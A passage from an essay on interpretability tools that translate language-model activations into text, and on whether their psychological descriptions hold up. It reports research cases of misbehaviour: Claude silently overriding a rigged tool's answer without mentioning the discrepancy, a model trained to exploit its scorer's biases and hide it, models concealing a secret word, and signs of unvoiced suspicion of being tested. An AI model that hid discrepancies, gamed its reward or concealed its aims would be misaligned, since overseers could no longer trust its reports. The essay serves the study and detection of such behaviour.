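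Another way to limit the choice of mapping would be to start from the network's own neurons. Many researchers had given up on this because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that they gave up too soon. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change to the model's size or training data. If this holds for language models, researchers may need fewer elaborate mappings, though they would still have to work out whether an interpretable neuron is part of a belief, a goal or neither.

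When several accounts fit, choosing between them matters if they predict different results in an untested case, and that case is the one to test. If two accounts both predict that removing a component will stop an error, a developer can rely on either.

### Tools that answer in sentences

Some leading research teams have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it was moving from reverse-engineering networks to more immediate safety problems. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, while translating its activations into text was proving tractable. The team now concentrates on work that could improve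 safety within about 18 months.

Lindsey gives two reasons relevant to the choice of vocabulary: newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less, and investigations of misconduct often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic already bases monitors on activation-to-text tools, but its team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

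Earlier tools such as *LatentQA* trained a model to answer questions about activations, which requires examples with at least roughly known answers. A question can also prompt a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both problems by training two modified copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

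‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the original activation, V the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. The finished systems had a squared error 60% to 80% lower than if they had always guessed the average activation.

These descriptions contain many psychological words. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it suspected the user was a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in another language. A cognitive description had led them to a training-level explanation. The data indicated where the behaviour came from, but not that "suspected" was the right word for the model's state.

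In another case, Claude had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Some of the descriptions referred to deception, but only as Claude gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that Claude had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate analysis of its internal features indicated that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied more on that result than on the tool's.

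### What does a successful reconstruction show?

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an announcement for general readers, says the company can't check a description of an activation directly because nobody knows what "thoughts" the activation encodes. The company instead counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld object that this tests whether a description identifies the activation, not whether it correctly explains what the activation does.

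Suppose a description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If we replaced the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed activation. Suppressing the state would be a better test, because a model that was softening bad news should then become blunter.

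The available evidence supports this objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims about the input text from the descriptions harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But false claims related to the text also helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones, and both trends were noisy. Their verbalizers often made false claims about the text throughout training. The experiments did not cover claims about what the model believed or intended, which are harder to check.

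The psychological words could also come from the verbalizer's own training. The verbalizer is a language model that learned from summaries of text that Claude had written before it learned to describe activations for reconstruction. If it writes "the model believes", that isn't independent evidence that "belief" is the right category. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which produces weaker claims because it reads out individual concepts from a model's intermediate layers. A readout such as "test" doesn't show whether the model believes it is being tested, but it doesn't include a guess about that either.

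### Checking the reports

One way to check these tools is to hide something in a model and see whether they find it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used models trained to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word in most cases by describing how each model's activations differed from those of the original model. The descriptions can therefore contain real information, but recovering the word does not show whether the model was trying to hide it.

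Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a harder test on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI auditors with access to the descriptions could discover the cause of its behaviour without seeing the training data. But when the team trained the tool on a later layer of the same model, the descriptions mentioned some of the biases without connecting them to the scoring system. So a description that doesn't mention a hidden aim is poor evidence that the model has none.

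More training does not reliably make the reports better. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions revealed hidden knowledge, a misleading hint or a silent fabrication. All the scores improved early in training, but some could fall if training went on for long. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, limited the growth of false claims by having the reconstructor predict a range of activations that fit a description instead of a single one. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks explanations claim by claim, but does not assess whether they describe what the model goes on to compute. A verbalizer could therefore become more accurate about the text while remaining wrong about the model's motives.

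The hardest reports to check are about states nobody planted, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this suspicion in descriptions of 50 tokens from each transcript. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they found signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten Claude never voiced the suspicion. The signs generally became less common when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and became more common when they steered Claude with a direction taken from prompts that said it was being tested.

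Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that tracks artificial prompts or benchmark formats would respond in the same way. This is a good objection to the prompt comparison but a weaker one to the steering result, because the researchers derived the steering direction by comparing a statement about testing with a matched control. Claude could still represent the topic of testing without believing that it is being tested. Two of 50 ordinary programming transcripts also showed the signs, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the topic alone could explain the result.

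Šekrst and Geld recommend separating the part of a description that identifies a state from the part about what the state does, and marking the second part as a hypothesis until an intervention supports it. The reconstructor makes such interventions fairly easy. Researchers can edit a description, turn the original and edited versions back into activations, and steer the model with the difference between them.

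Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6. They asked for an odd number while a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions. Claude gave odd numbers more often when they steered it with the difference between the two versions than when they steered it with a random direction. They took this as evidence that the descriptions had captured Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld agree that the internal state affects the choice, but point out that it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain answers.

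A further experiment could help distinguish a belief about the reward from a mere representation of the instruction. Researchers would add credible evidence that the reward no longer applies, while leaving the original instruction in the prompt. A belief about the reward should then change, whereas a representation of the instruction should stay much the same. Friedman and Duede would call such a test severe if the belief hypothesis, were it false, would almost certainly fail. Passing once would not meet that standard, but the researchers could repeat the test with different rewards, tasks and kinds of evidence.

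A monitor that only flags transcripts for staff to read doesn't need this work. But an investigator who reports that a model broke into a system because it "believed it was in a test" is making a causal claim. To support it, the investigator needs to show that changing the supposed belief would have changed what the model did.
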